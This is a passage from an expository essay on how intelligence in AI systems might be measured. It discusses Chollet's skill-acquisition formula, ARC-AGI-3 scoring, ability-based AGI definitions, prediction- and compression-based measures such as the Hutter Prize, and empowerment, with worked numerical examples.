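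Skill is better evidence of intelligence in people than in machines. A strong human chess player, for example, must have learned the game using abilities that also work on other subjects. Chollet therefore wants to measure how efficiently a system acquires skills.

### Chollet's formula

Chollet separates the *intelligent system*, which learns, from the *skill program* it produces, which is a frozen copy of what it has learned about one task. The finished bird model on the laptop would be a skill program. It has skill, but by this measure only the learning program that made it has intelligence. The formula is

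intelligence = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E)]

The tasks in the average are the *scope*. For each task, θ is the skill level at which the tester counts the task as solved, and ω is the value of reaching that level. C is a *curriculum*, one possible course of training, and p(C) is its probability. The sum includes only the curricula that get the system to θ, so a system that reaches θ in 60% of its training runs gets no credit for the other 40%.

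The other three terms are each a fraction of the length of the shortest program that solves the task to the required level. Suppose this program is 1,000 bits long.

*Priors*, P, are the fraction of the solution that the system has at the start. If the solution takes 1,000 bits to write, but only 800 for someone with access to the untrained system, P is 0.2. Knowledge unrelated to the task adds almost nothing to P, so knowing French would barely change the P of a system that solves mazes.

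*Experience*, E, is the relevant new information that the system receives during training. If a fast learner absorbs everything it needs from the first ten lessons of a 100-lesson course, only those ten count against it, while all 100 count against a slow learner that needs the whole course.

*Generalisation difficulty* (GD) is how much of the solution is still missing, given the untrained system and the shortest program that gets every training example right. Chollet describes it as the part of the solution that these two explain, but his formula gives the part they leave unexplained. In his example, a learner sees that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true", and one of the shortest rules that fits is "true if above 0". The test then includes −0.1, which is "true". The short rule fails, while a program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would succeed. If the tester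 had made −0.1 "false", the short rule would have worked, so GD depends on what the test contains.

Here are some invented values for three systems that all solve the task.

| System | Priors | Experience | Difficulty | GD / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Slow learner | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Program with most of the solution built in | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

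The built-in program may well be the best at the task, but its priors lower its score in two ways. They increase the denominator, and they reduce the numerator because a system that already contains most of the solution has little left to generalise. Dividing bits by tries put the searcher that gave up after one guess in first place. This formula avoids that problem because a learner that gives up doesn't reach θ and so scores nothing.

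The tester still chooses θ, ω and the scope, and Chollet says the value of one scope over another is "entirely subjective". Like universal intelligence, the formula depends on a reference machine and on program lengths that nobody can calculate in general. Chollet leaves out computing time, energy and risk, though he thinks testers could add them. He also assumes the system is trying to produce a skilled program and doesn't model why it would, so a paperclip maximiser would still get an unfairly low score for making staples.

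### Why human tasks and human knowledge?

Chollet compares intelligence to physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim and throw well, so a set of sports tests would produce a general factor much like *g*. But nobody would conclude that a very fit person can cope with any physical environment, such as the surface of Venus. Human minds seem to be limited in a similar way. People are very good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. IQ tests don't reveal such limits, because there is no point in giving people tasks that no one can do.

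Chollet concludes from this and from the no-free-lunch theorem that any measure of intelligence needs a scope, and that a human-centred one is "not only legitimate, it is necessary". His argument supports the need for some scope better than the need for a human one. The two-plate test of cleaner wrasse also had a scope, but it was based roughly on the fish's own way of life. Chollet also makes the more modest claim that human tasks are the only scope researchers can meaningfully assess at the moment. That is plausible for AI, but it doesn't show that intelligence itself is limited to human tasks.

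The same reasoning leads Chollet to base his test on human innate knowledge. Nobody can calculate a system's priors (P), so the practical way to compare two systems fairly is to give them tasks for which their priors are similar. He draws on the psychological theory of *Core Knowledge*, which holds that people are born with assumptions about objects, agents with goals, small numbers, and basic geometry. A test built on these shouldn't use words, arrows, pictures of cats, or anything else that people have to learn about. Chollet admits that psychologists haven't settled what is innate, and that his own test may not capture it well.

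That test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), shows about three pairs of coloured grids and asks the test-taker to work out the rule and apply it to another grid. It limits how many examples each task provides, but it can't limit what a model saw beforehand. A developer could generate millions of similar puzzles and train a model on them, giving it experience that the score doesn't count. ARC Prize found a sign of such experience in Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which correctly used the test's colour for each digit although the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the test.

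### Games with an unexplained aim

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the static puzzles with games. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's paper introducing the benchmark, a player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nothing happens until the player acts. The games contain no language or familiar symbols, and the first level of each is easy so that the player can learn what the controls do.

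Human players got no instructions for the individual games, but they knew they would earn $5 for each one they solved. AI models get a short message saying they are playing a game and their goal is to win. Neither group is told what counts as winning. The developers have already fixed the winning condition, so players have to discover someone else's goal. That is hard, but it is different from deciding for themselves what is worth doing, so ARC Prize is generous in calling this a test of "goal-setting".

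The score compares the number of actions a model takes on each level with a human baseline:

level score = (baseline actions / model's actions)²

ARC Prize caps the level score at 115%, although the formula printed in the paper would allow 132%. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. The final score is the average over all the games and can't exceed 100%.

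The squaring alone can change which of two systems ranks higher. Suppose one system finishes all five levels but takes twice as many actions as the baseline, while another matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck.

| How the tester scores each level | Slow finisher | Efficient but stuck |
|---|---|---|
| Completed or not | 100% | 40% |
| Baseline actions / actions taken | 50% | 40% |
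| The same ratio squared | 25% | 40% |

ARC Prize squares the ratio to penalise inefficient play more heavily. The aim is reasonable, but squaring means that a system can finish every game and still get a low score.

"Humans can solve 100% of the environments" means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. ARC Prize kept only games that met this threshold, though six or more people finished many of them. The baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it, so those who got stuck don't affect it. A person scored the same way who matched the baseline on two levels out of five and then gave up would get 20%. An average member of the public would therefore score less than 100%, perhaps a lot less.

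### From 0.50% to 62.7%

According to the paper's April 2026 revision, the best score at the March release was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Opus 4.6. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.40%, and the best OpenAI and xAI models scored 0.20% and 0.10%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, the highest score ARC Prize had reported for any model under those conditions. The 99.9% score came from the other harness.

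ARC Prize had expected that even an AI that could solve the games would need many more actions than people. It now reports that Astra, in the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. In a comment that OpenAI published with the model, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize calls this a "meaningful step change", partly because of how efficiently Astra learns.

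But actions are only one resource, and reasoning doesn't count as an action, however long it takes. Astra's maximum-effort run in that harness cost $17,332 for 55 games, or about $315 each, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted. So Astra does better than people if the tester counts actions, but it costs about 25 times as much per game. The human cost also depends on what is included. Most of the $13 paid for people's time, and the same amount of energy as their brains used would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game if bought as electricity.

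The jump in scores probably also exaggerates how much AI improved overall. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version of the test as "easy for humans, hard for AI", so the test concentrates on the human abilities that models lack. Suppose a model does 90 of 100 equally important human tasks perfectly, and a test includes only the other ten. If the model's score on that test rises from 0.5% to 62.7%, its average over all 100 tasks rises only from about 90% to 96%, though the ten tasks may be the most interesting ones.

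It's also unclear what held the earlier models back. Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a version of one game, then 97.1% when it used a harness built by researchers at Duke University. In another game it scored 0% with or without the harness. ARC Prize concludes that perceiving the grid wasn't the limiting factor. But the Duke harness let the model run code on earlier frames, so the code may have handled some of the perception. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues instead that performance depends on perception and not on planning. If so, part of the early gap between models and people was a gap in perception, like the one between the Khepera robot and the dog.

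A high score is still good evidence that a model can work out the rules and aim of an unfamiliar game from a small number of moves. Memorisation is a poor explanation for such a score because the official games are private and were designed to differ from the public ones. Luck is also a poor explanation, because ARC Prize aimed to reject any level that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 attempts. It is much less clear how far this ability extends beyond such games. ARC Prize says that Astra's result isn't proof of artificial general intelligence (AGI), since the games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of life. Under Chollet's own guidelines, there should be evidence that a test's scores predict success on real tasks, and he acknowledged in 2019 that the original ARC had none.

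### Ten human abilities in equal parts

A tester can also cover human intelligence by listing its parts. AI researchers have mostly argued about general intelligence without consulting psychologists' work on it, as *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) points out. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is an exception. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It bases its list of abilities on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides human ability into broad groups according to which test scores rise and fall together.

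They adapt human tests to ten abilities, each worth 10%. A score of 100% means AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
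| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5 does at least as well as GPT-4 on every ability and better on seven, so it ranks higher under any weighting that gives those seven some importance. The totals depend much more on which abilities are included. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical abilities because they want to measure the mind rather than the senses or limbs. But *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists 16 broad abilities in the psychologist Kevin McGrew's version of the theory, including smell, touch, the sense of one's own movements, and physical coordination. If a tester added those four with equal weight and GPT-5 scored zero on them, its total would fall from 57% to 41%. If the tester instead dropped long-term memory storage, the total would rise to 63%.

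The list also doesn't separate mental abilities from physical ones consistently. It excludes touch but includes the abilities to keep a musical beat, speak in a natural voice and move a mouse pointer quickly.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) separates the theory, which psychologists developed without AI in mind, from the decisions about how to adapt the tests, weight the abilities and award a pass. A century of research supports the theory but not the decision to weight the abilities equally. The paper also notes that the definition doesn't specify whether a system can pass if it performs well only when someone prompts it.

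The theory itself may be incomplete because, like *g*, it is based on differences between individuals. It could miss an ability that everyone has to about the same degree, and a machine might lack that ability.

### Comparing a system with a task

An average score gives little information about whether a system will succeed at a particular task. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that scores 79.8% on a mathematics competition. Using that average to predict success on each question would give the same probability for the easiest question as for the hardest.

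Zhou and colleagues used a language model to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. Following written descriptions of the levels, the model rated each question on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science, and understanding other minds. Level 0 means that the question doesn't require the ability, and the top level is "5 or above", which leaves room for harder questions later. In the Sally-Anne test, for instance, Sally puts a marble in a basket and Anne moves it while Sally is away. Predicting where Sally will look for it might need level 4 in understanding minds and level 0 in arithmetic. Zhou and colleagues then used the questions to estimate the abilities of 15 models.

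Suppose a system's levels on four of the scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question requires 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system should fail because its level on the second scale is only 2 and the question requires 4. Its surplus on the third scale doesn't make up for this. Comparing averages would wrongly predict success, since the system's levels average 2.25 and the question's demands average 1.25.

Some of the scales cover things that make a question harder or easier without requiring a different ability. If a question contains ten simple sums and all ten must be right, someone who gets each sum right 95% of the time will pass about 60% of the time. Another scale covers questions whose answers a model may have seen in training. Zhou and colleagues also rate how easy each answer is to guess. They report that their ratings predicted success on individual questions better than methods that learn directly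 from the text, especially on new kinds of task.

With this method, the tester no longer has to decide how much logic matters compared with science, because each task has its own demands. Unlike IQ, the levels also don't depend on which other systems took the test. But someone still had to choose the 18 scales and describe the levels. Zhou and colleagues think that working memory and processing speed, which make up a fifth of Hendrycks and colleagues' score, aren't very informative about AI. If a task needs an ability that isn't on the list, the comparison may wrongly predict success. And two systems with different strengths still can't be ranked overall until someone specifies which tasks they will face.

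### Are people general?

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), co-written by the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, argues that human-centred definitions of intelligence set the wrong target. It claims that people are specialists who mistake themselves for generalists because they can't see their own blind spots. Its example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best human chess player ever, who is superb compared with other people but not good compared with ordinary chess programs.

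They conclude that a definition based on human abilities contradicts itself if it uses the word "general", and they raise this objection to both Chollet's and Hendrycks's definitions. Truly general definitions, such as Legg and Hutter's, fail because no system with finite resources can do well at everything.

Neither objection seriously weakens a metric. Chollet explicitly says that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense, and his formula would work just as well under another name. Legg and Hutter's test can rank systems even if none of them can get a perfect score. The objections are stronger when applied to what AI researchers should aim for, which is Goldfeder and colleagues' main subject. If researchers think people are fully general, they may not try to build systems that do useful things no person can.

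LeCun had already argued about this in public. In December 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, who side with LeCun, Hassabis holds that brains are "in fact extremely general" and can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis.

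Hassabis's distinction is a good one. A child who could learn any of the world's languages has a general ability, even if she only ever speaks two. Carlsen's losses to computers show that people have limits, but not that they can learn only a narrow range of things.

Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people don't have unlimited time and memory, and under real constraints can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. The second point is also true of computers, so it doesn't show that people are more specialised than anything else. With 100 on-off inputs, a complete list of answers to one yes-or-no problem would need about 10³⁰ entries, more than any computer could store, and most such problems have no pattern that would shorten the list.

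Their point about resources is better. With unlimited time and memory, a cheap laptop could also compute anything computable, so this sense of "general" doesn't distinguish a laptop from a brain. People seem impressive because they learn so much in a few decades with a limited brain. Measuring that requires a list of things to learn and a limit on resources, which reintroduces most of Chollet's choices.

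### Measuring the speed of adaptation

Goldfeder and colleagues propose *superhuman adaptable intelligence* as an alternative aim. A system has it if it can adapt to exceed people at any task they can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure this by how fast the system acquires new skills. They think this measure avoids testing an endless list of abilities and makes progress easy to track.

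Measuring learning speed still requires a list of tasks. Suppose system A takes 10 hours to learn to fold proteins and 90 hours to learn to fold laundry, while system B takes 40 hours for each. With equal weights, A averages 50 hours and B averages 40, so B is faster. If protein folding has more than 5/8 of the weight, A is faster. A is also faster with equal weights if the tester averages speeds instead of times, because A then averages 0.056 tasks per hour and B averages 0.025.

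The required level of performance matters too, since a system that quickly becomes competent may take longer to become excellent. For human tasks, the definition sets that level at "exceed humans", so people remain the baseline even though the proposal objects to using them as one. Outside the human range, the definition includes only tasks that have "utility". Goldfeder and colleagues say they haven't defined utility precisely, and suggest economic value or social agreement as possible criteria. They consider the choice largely separate from their argument, but in a metric it determines which systems rank highest.

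Measuring speed alone also rewards prior knowledge. A system with the skill built in needs no time to learn it, so it would look perfectly adaptable. Chollet's formula corrects for this by counting priors, and any measure of adaptation would need a similar correction.

If one system learned every useful task faster than another, to every level of skill anyone cared about, these choices would not affect their ranking. But Goldfeder and colleagues expect specialists to beat generalists, because a system that uses its resources to work on proteins has fewer left for doing laundry. If they are right, one of the best systems will rarely beat another on every useful task, and their ranking will usually depend on which tasks the tester considers useful.

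## Measuring prediction or compression instead of goals

Testers who can't agree on which tasks are useful could try to score what a system understands instead of what it achieves. Gamez proposes doing this by measuring how well the system predicts. His strong and weak agents can predict equally well what would happen if someone pushed the heavy rock, so the weak agent doesn't need a crane to score as well as the strong one. A paperclip maximiser that never makes a staple may still predict exactly how a staple machine will behave.

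Accurate predictions also help with almost any goal, because someone who knows what each available action would lead to can choose the one that suits them. Gamez hypothesizes that prediction is the most important component of intelligence, and that an accurate measure of a system's predictions would therefore also measure its intelligence. He cites theories that the brain's main function is to predict its environment, but concedes that there is little evidence for these theories.

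### Gamez's measure step by step

The measure uses a system's internal states, such as its sensor readings, because a robot, a dog and a person sense different things in the same room.

1. The tester chooses the internal states and identifies the system's predictions about them. Each prediction is a set of probabilities, such as a 70% chance that a sensor will read 35 in two seconds and a 30% chance that it will read 37.
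2. The tester compares the predicted probabilities, p, with the actual ones, q, using the *Hellinger distance*, H = √(½ Σ(√p − √q)²). This is 0 if the two sets are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The match is 1 − H.
3. The tester adds up the matches over all the internal states, all the future times, and all the situations that the system can tell apart.
4. Simple environments are easier to predict, so the tester multiplies the total by K/L, the length of the system's predictions after compression divided by their length before it.
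5. To combine several environments, the tester adds up the scores and multiplies by the complexity of all the environments together, divided by the sum of their separate complexities.

Suppose a light is certain to come on, and a system gives it a 50% chance. The differences between the square roots are −0.29 and 0.71, and their squares add up to 0.59. Half of that is 0.29, whose square root is 0.54, so the match is 0.46. A system that knows nothing about the light therefore scores nearly half the maximum. If a sensor has ten possible readings and the system gives each a 10% chance, the match falls to 0.17, so the score for an uninformed guess depends on how many values the tester distinguishes. Gamez suggests subtracting the match that random guessing would get, but worries that some systems would then have negative intelligence.

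The correction for complexity in step 4 can reward bad predictions. Suppose the light is always on, and two systems each make 1,000 predictions about it, stored in 8 bits each. One always gives the light a 100% chance of being on. Its predictions are identical, so they might compress to 1% of their length, which gives a score of 1,000 × 1 × 0.01, or 10. The other tosses a coin each time and gives the light either an 80% or a 90% chance of being on. Its average match is only 0.72, but each prediction contains a random bit, so its predictions can't compress to less than an eighth of their length. It scores about 90. Using the complexity of what happened, instead of that of the predictions, would fix this.

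Step 5 is meant to stop a system from doubling its score by facing the same environment twice. With two nearly identical environments the multiplier is about 1/2, so a system that scores 10 in each gets 10 overall. But adding a third, unrelated environment of the same complexity raises the multiplier to 2/3. A system that scores 10 in each of the first two and 0 in the third now gets 13.3, while one that scores 0 in the first two and 10 in the third gets 6.7. The first two together still count twice as much as the third, although they contain little more than one environment does.

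Gamez calls the resulting score *crystallized* intelligence and its rate of change *fluid* intelligence. Psychologists use "fluid intelligence" slightly differently, to mean the ability to solve new problems. A brilliant person in a completely familiar room has nothing left to learn there, so their fluid intelligence on Gamez's measure is 0, lower than that of a slower learner who had just walked in.

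### What the maze experiment tested

Gamez tried the measure on a simple program in a maze of walls, empty squares and rewards. The program could sense its own square and the squares in front and to either side, and could turn or jump forward. It used past experience to predict what it would sense after each action, and gave every possibility the same probability if it had no relevant experience. The rewards were another thing to predict and didn't add to the score.

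To find the actual probabilities, Gamez switched off the program's learning and recorded what happened when it tried every movement in every location. He then switched learning on and tracked both kinds of intelligence while the program explored. The experiment shows that a computer can calculate the scores in real time for a small system. Because Gamez tested only one simple agent, the experiment doesn't show whether the measure ranks different systems sensibly.

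A tester can try everything in only a few environments. If an event happens only once, the tester might assign the observed outcome a probability of 1 and calculate the match from that, but this rewards overconfidence. When an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who says so gets an average match of 0.52. One who says the event is certain gets 1 if it happens and 0 otherwise, averaging 0.70.

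Gamez also acknowledges that a final score would require testing the system in every possible environment, so any real score is relative to the environments tested. He considers this reasonable, because the intelligent systems we know of understand only some environments. Another limitation is that the choice of internal states depends on the observer, who could choose a brain's neurons or its blood flow.

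A system can also inflate its score by creating thousands of counters that go up by 1 at every step and predicting them perfectly. The correction for complexity reduces the credit for each counter, but the counters work in every environment, so the total can still be large. Gamez suggests giving more weight to internal states that are statistically connected to the environment. That would exclude the counters, but only because the tester has decided that predictions should be about the outside world.

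### Outputs per bit

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, also avoids specifying goals, but counts what a system can produce instead of checking its predictions. The *intelligence density* of a system is

I = log₂ N / C

where N is the number of independent outputs it can give to different inputs, and C is the length in bits of a full description of the system. Two outputs are independent if knowing one doesn't help to describe the other more briefly.

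Suppose a table lists the products of all pairs of whole numbers below 100. It has 10,000 entries and, at Choi's estimate of about 7 bits each, takes 70,000 bits, so its density is 13.3/70,000, or about 0.0002. The method children learn at school needs only the single-digit table and some rules for carrying, about 800 bits, so its density on the same problems is about 0.017. For 100-digit numbers, the method still takes 800 bits and its density rises to 0.83, while a table of all the products wouldn't fit in the universe.

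Choi uses this contrast to separate memorising from knowing. A system *memorises* if its description grows with the number of outputs, and it *knows* a subject if its description stays the same length while the number of outputs grows without limit. An electronic circuit for adding 32-bit numbers therefore doesn't know addition, because longer numbers need a larger circuit, though a program that gives the same answers may know it.

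The distinction handles the enormous table of precomputed answers that Legg and Hutter's definition would count as highly intelligent, but it is less useful for ranking. Choi estimates that a human brain contains about 10¹⁴ bits, so a person who multiplies perfectly has about a hundred-billionth of the density of the 800-bit method. Choi attributes this to the person's breadth and relies mainly on the test for knowing. But a person and a short addition program both pass that test, so it can't determine which is more intelligent.

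According to Choi, the definition measures the capacity that makes achieving goals possible, without anyone having to specify the goals. But a program that repeats every question it receives might take only 100 bits. Its output is different for each question, and the outputs are as independent as the questions. On multiplication questions, its density is eight times that of the school method and it passes the test for knowing, but it never gets a product right.

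To exclude the program that repeats questions, the tester has to require correct answers. Choi keeps correctness out of the formula, and says that a system with wrong outputs can be a powerful but badly calibrated generaliser. Yet Choi also describes knowing as producing correct outputs, and relies on correctness to deal with a source of pure random noise, which Choi admits technically passes. Correctness depends on the subject, as Choi says, since 1 + 1 = 0 is right in some kinds of arithmetic. In conversation, it may depend on an evaluator's judgement. So the definition avoids goals only if it accepts the program that repeats questions.

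Measuring independence requires deciding which differences between outputs count, though it doesn't require a standard of success. In Choi's example, an ordinary compression program treats "a lovely dog" and "an adorable dog" as nearly the same output, while a poet treats them as two different ones. An ideal observer who could find the shortest description of everything would settle which differences count, but nobody can compute those descriptions.

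### Why prediction and compression are equivalent

A file's compressed size is much easier to measure than the number of independent outputs, and it also measures prediction. Suppose a program reads a text and gives a probability to each possible next letter. It gives the first three letters that occur probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2. *Arithmetic coding* turns these predictions into a short code. It starts with all the numbers from 0 to 1, keeps the half that stands for the first letter, then a quarter of that for the second letter, then half of what is left. The remaining range is 1/16 wide, so specifying a number inside it takes about 4 bits. A receiver with the same prediction program can divide the range the same way and recover the letters.

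A letter with a predicted probability of p takes −log₂ p bits to encode. A letter the program gave a 99% chance takes about 0.01 bits, while one it gave a 1-in-27 chance takes 4.8. Better predictions therefore produce smaller files. A compressor can also act as a predictor by giving more probability to continuations that add fewer bits. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* that developers train language models to minimise this same number of bits.

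The Hutter Prize, which Marcus Hutter has funded since 2006, pays people to compress text, currently a one-gigabyte extract from Wikipedia, without losing any of it. The score is the combined size of the compressed file and the programs, so nobody can win by hiding the text in the decompressor. Each 1% improvement on the record earns about €5,000. The total was about 117 million bytes in 2019, and a winning entry in July 2026 reduced it to about 100 million, roughly a tenth of the extract's size.

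The Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* argues that intelligence is a slippery concept but "file sizes are hard numbers". A program has to find regularities in Wikipedia to compress it well, and the organisers think an ultimate compressor would have to understand all human knowledge. However, the rules let entrants tune a program to the contest's one file, and it may fail on any other input, so a winner may be as specialised as Deep Blue.

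Program size matters a lot here. A language model with 7 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 14 gigabytes, so it would lose even if it compressed the Wikipedia extract to nothing. The rules also limit memory to 10 gigabytes and forbid graphics processors. If there were 14,000 gigabytes of text to compress, the same model would add only 0.1% of the text's original size to the total, and its better predictions could easily make up for that. So the amount of text helps determine whether a small program or a large model scores higher.

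### Does compression track benchmark scores?

Huang and colleagues tested whether models that compress text better also score higher on benchmarks. Ignoring model size, they measured how many bits per character each of 31 public models needed to compress web pages, computer code and mathematics papers. They chose recent text because the models were unlikely to have been trained on it. They then compared these compression rates with the models' scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics.

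The correlation between average bits per character and average score was very strong, at −0.93. It is negative because fewer bits mean better compression. A straight-line fit predicted a model's average score with a typical error of about 3 percentage points. The models came from different organisations and had different designs, so the result doesn't just reflect larger and smaller versions of one model.

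The correlation was much weaker when the compressed text didn't match the benchmark, as with web pages for mathematics or code for general knowledge. On one benchmark drawn largely from exams and textbooks, replacing the web pages with textbooks strengthened the correlation from −0.89 to −0.93. For mathematics problems that models solved by writing programs, a mixture of code and mathematics papers predicted scores better than either alone. A tester who uses compression to predict success therefore still has to know which tasks matter.

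Huang and colleagues also left three models from one family out of the mathematics analysis, because those models had probably seen some of the benchmark questions in training. The three scored higher than expected from their compression. This is a good argument for using compression to check benchmark scores, since a tester can collect new text every month more easily than new exam questions.

Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) repeated the coding comparison with newer models in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* and found no clear linear relationship. They then tested more programming languages and more kinds of task, such as explaining and repairing code, and gave the models a little extra training in how to format answers. One model's blank answers on a single benchmark fell from 136 to one after this training.

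With these changes, compression had a correlation of −0.956 with the logarithm of the score, rather than with the score itself. On this curve, each equal saving in bits multiplies the score by the same factor, for example from 10% to 20% and then to 40%. The fit was worse for code repair and for the database language SQL. Whether the relationship is a line or a curve affects how much higher a score to expect from a given improvement in compression, but not the ranking, because better compression goes with a higher score either way.

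Both sets of results come from models released in 2025 or earlier. Huang and colleagues tested only *base models*, which have learned to predict text but haven't had the later training that turns them into assistants. That training makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text, so its compression score may fall as it becomes more useful. Compression is also a poor measure of how well a model uses its time. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra did far better with maximum reasoning effort than with low effort, and how well the trained model compresses text can't explain that difference.

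### Why the reference machine matters less for prediction

Changing the reference machine can reverse a ranking based on rewards, but it usually harms a predictor much less. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) explains why, using an ideal predictor that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. Like AIXI, this predictor first gives more weight to shorter programs that could be producing the data, then shifts weight towards those that predict well.

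Suppose a deterministic 1,000-bit program produces an endless sequence. The probabilities that the ideal predictor gives to wrong answers add up to at most about 1,000 × ln 2, or 693, over the whole sequence. If another reference machine needs a ten-bit interpreter to run the same program, the limit rises to about 700. An increase of seven hardly matters over a million predictions. In universal intelligence, by contrast, ten-bit interpreters can change the relative importance of two environments by a factor of a million.

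The difference arises because a predictor's weights are only its initial estimates, which evidence can correct. Suppose the data consist of one complicated picture, repeated forever. A machine with that picture built into its programming language might predict even the first copy, while an ordinary machine could make hundreds of thousands of errors on it. After that, both can predict the later copies almost perfectly. In universal intelligence, the weights are part of the final score, so evidence can't correct them.

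This protection fails when there is little data. For any short sequence and any continuation, some reference machine predicts that continuation. Rathmanner and Hutter suggest putting earlier knowledge, perhaps all of science, in front of the sequence so that it is no longer short. This would help more with a scientist's computer, which can be given that knowledge, than with a test of an octopus, which can't.

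The interpreter may also be long. If it takes a million bits, the limit rises by nearly 700,000 errors, which makes it useless over a thousand predictions. Nobody can run the ideal predictor, because it requires Kolmogorov complexity, and its guarantees don't automatically apply to the compressors people use.

The guarantee applies to only one predictor on one sequence. Suppose one system predicts weather better and another predicts share prices better. To rank them by average accuracy, the tester has to weight the two kinds of data. If the weights come from a reference machine, changing the machine can reverse the ranking, just as it can with rewards.

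### What the tester still has to choose

The tester has to decide which variables a system should predict. Only a perfect predictor would know enough to serve every goal, and real systems have to ignore most of what they could predict. A driver watches pedestrians and pays little attention to clouds, while a passenger might do the opposite. If the test weights every point in their field of view equally, the passenger may well score higher, because the sky takes up more of the view. Compression has the same problem. Suppose one model saves half a bit on each of 1,000 formatting characters, and another saves 10 bits on each of 20 important facts. The first saves 500 bits and the second only 200, though most people would rather consult the second.

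The tester also needs a *loss function*, a rule for how heavily each error counts. Suppose ten events are certain to happen. A cautious forecaster gives each an 80% chance, while a bold one gives nine of them a 99% chance and the tenth 0.1%.

| Forecaster | Average Hellinger match (higher is better) | Total bits (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.68 | 3.2 |
| Bold | 0.84 | 10.1 |

The bold forecaster is better by Gamez's measure and the cautious one is better by compression, because almost all of the bold forecaster's bits come from one confident mistake. Which rule is appropriate depends on how much harm such a mistake does, and that depends on what someone wants from the forecasts. A prediction score therefore still presupposes a goal, even though its formula doesn't mention one. If one forecaster gives the actual outcome a higher probability than the other does in all ten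 cases, that forecaster wins under both rules, however the tester weights the events.

It's hard to rank a system that predicts well but never acts. Most people can predict what one turn will do to a Rubik's cube, but they can't find a sequence of turns that solves it, even though 20 or fewer are always enough. Asking them to predict which sequence would solve the cube is the same as asking them to solve it.

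Rathmanner and Hutter suggest that optimal intelligence may be just optimal inference combined with optimal decision making. If so, a weather model that never acts has at most one of the two parts, however good its forecasts are. Forecasts may be enough for a farmer who only wants to know when to harvest, but not for someone choosing a robot to run the farm alone, so it is better to report prediction and decision making separately. Combining them into one ranking would require a weight for acting well, and what counts as acting well depends on the goal.

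## Measuring options and resources instead of goals

A tester who wants to score actions without choosing a goal can reward whatever helps with most goals. Energy, money and room to move are useful whether a system's goal is to make paperclips or staples. Some researchers therefore count the options open to a system, and others measure the resources it collects.

### Empowerment

In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv look for one quantity behind several kinds of advantage. A bacterium does better with more sugar around it, a chimpanzee with higher rank, and a person with more money, and each of these advantages brings more options. They also mention the board game Othello, in which strategy improved greatly once players discovered the value of having many moves available.

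Counting moves isn't enough, because two moves may have the same result and one move may have different results on different occasions. Klyubin and colleagues instead treat the agent's body and surroundings as a communication channel, like a telephone line. The agent sends a message by acting, and the message arrives as a later reading on its own sensors. *Empowerment* is the capacity of this channel, the most information about the actions that could reach the sensors:

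empowerment = max I(A; S)

A is a sequence of n actions, S is the sensor reading after the last one, and I is the average number of bits that the reading reveals about the actions. The maximum covers every way of choosing the actions, including at random.

*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) shows that if each action has one definite result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different sensor readings the agent can bring about. Noise lowers it. A robot that can turn left or right has 1 bit of empowerment if it always turns the way it chose, but only 0.53 bits if it turns the wrong way one time in ten.

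Suppose an agent on a grid can move north, south, east or west, or stay put. A move into a wall leaves it in the same cell. Here is its empowerment for one step, with a sensor that reports its exact cell and with one that reports only its column.

| Position | Exact cell | Column only |
|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 5 readings, 2.32 bits | 3 readings, 1.58 bits |
| Against the east wall | 4 readings, 2 bits | 2 readings, 1 bit |
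| In an east–west corridor | 3 readings, 1.58 bits | 3 readings, 1.58 bits |

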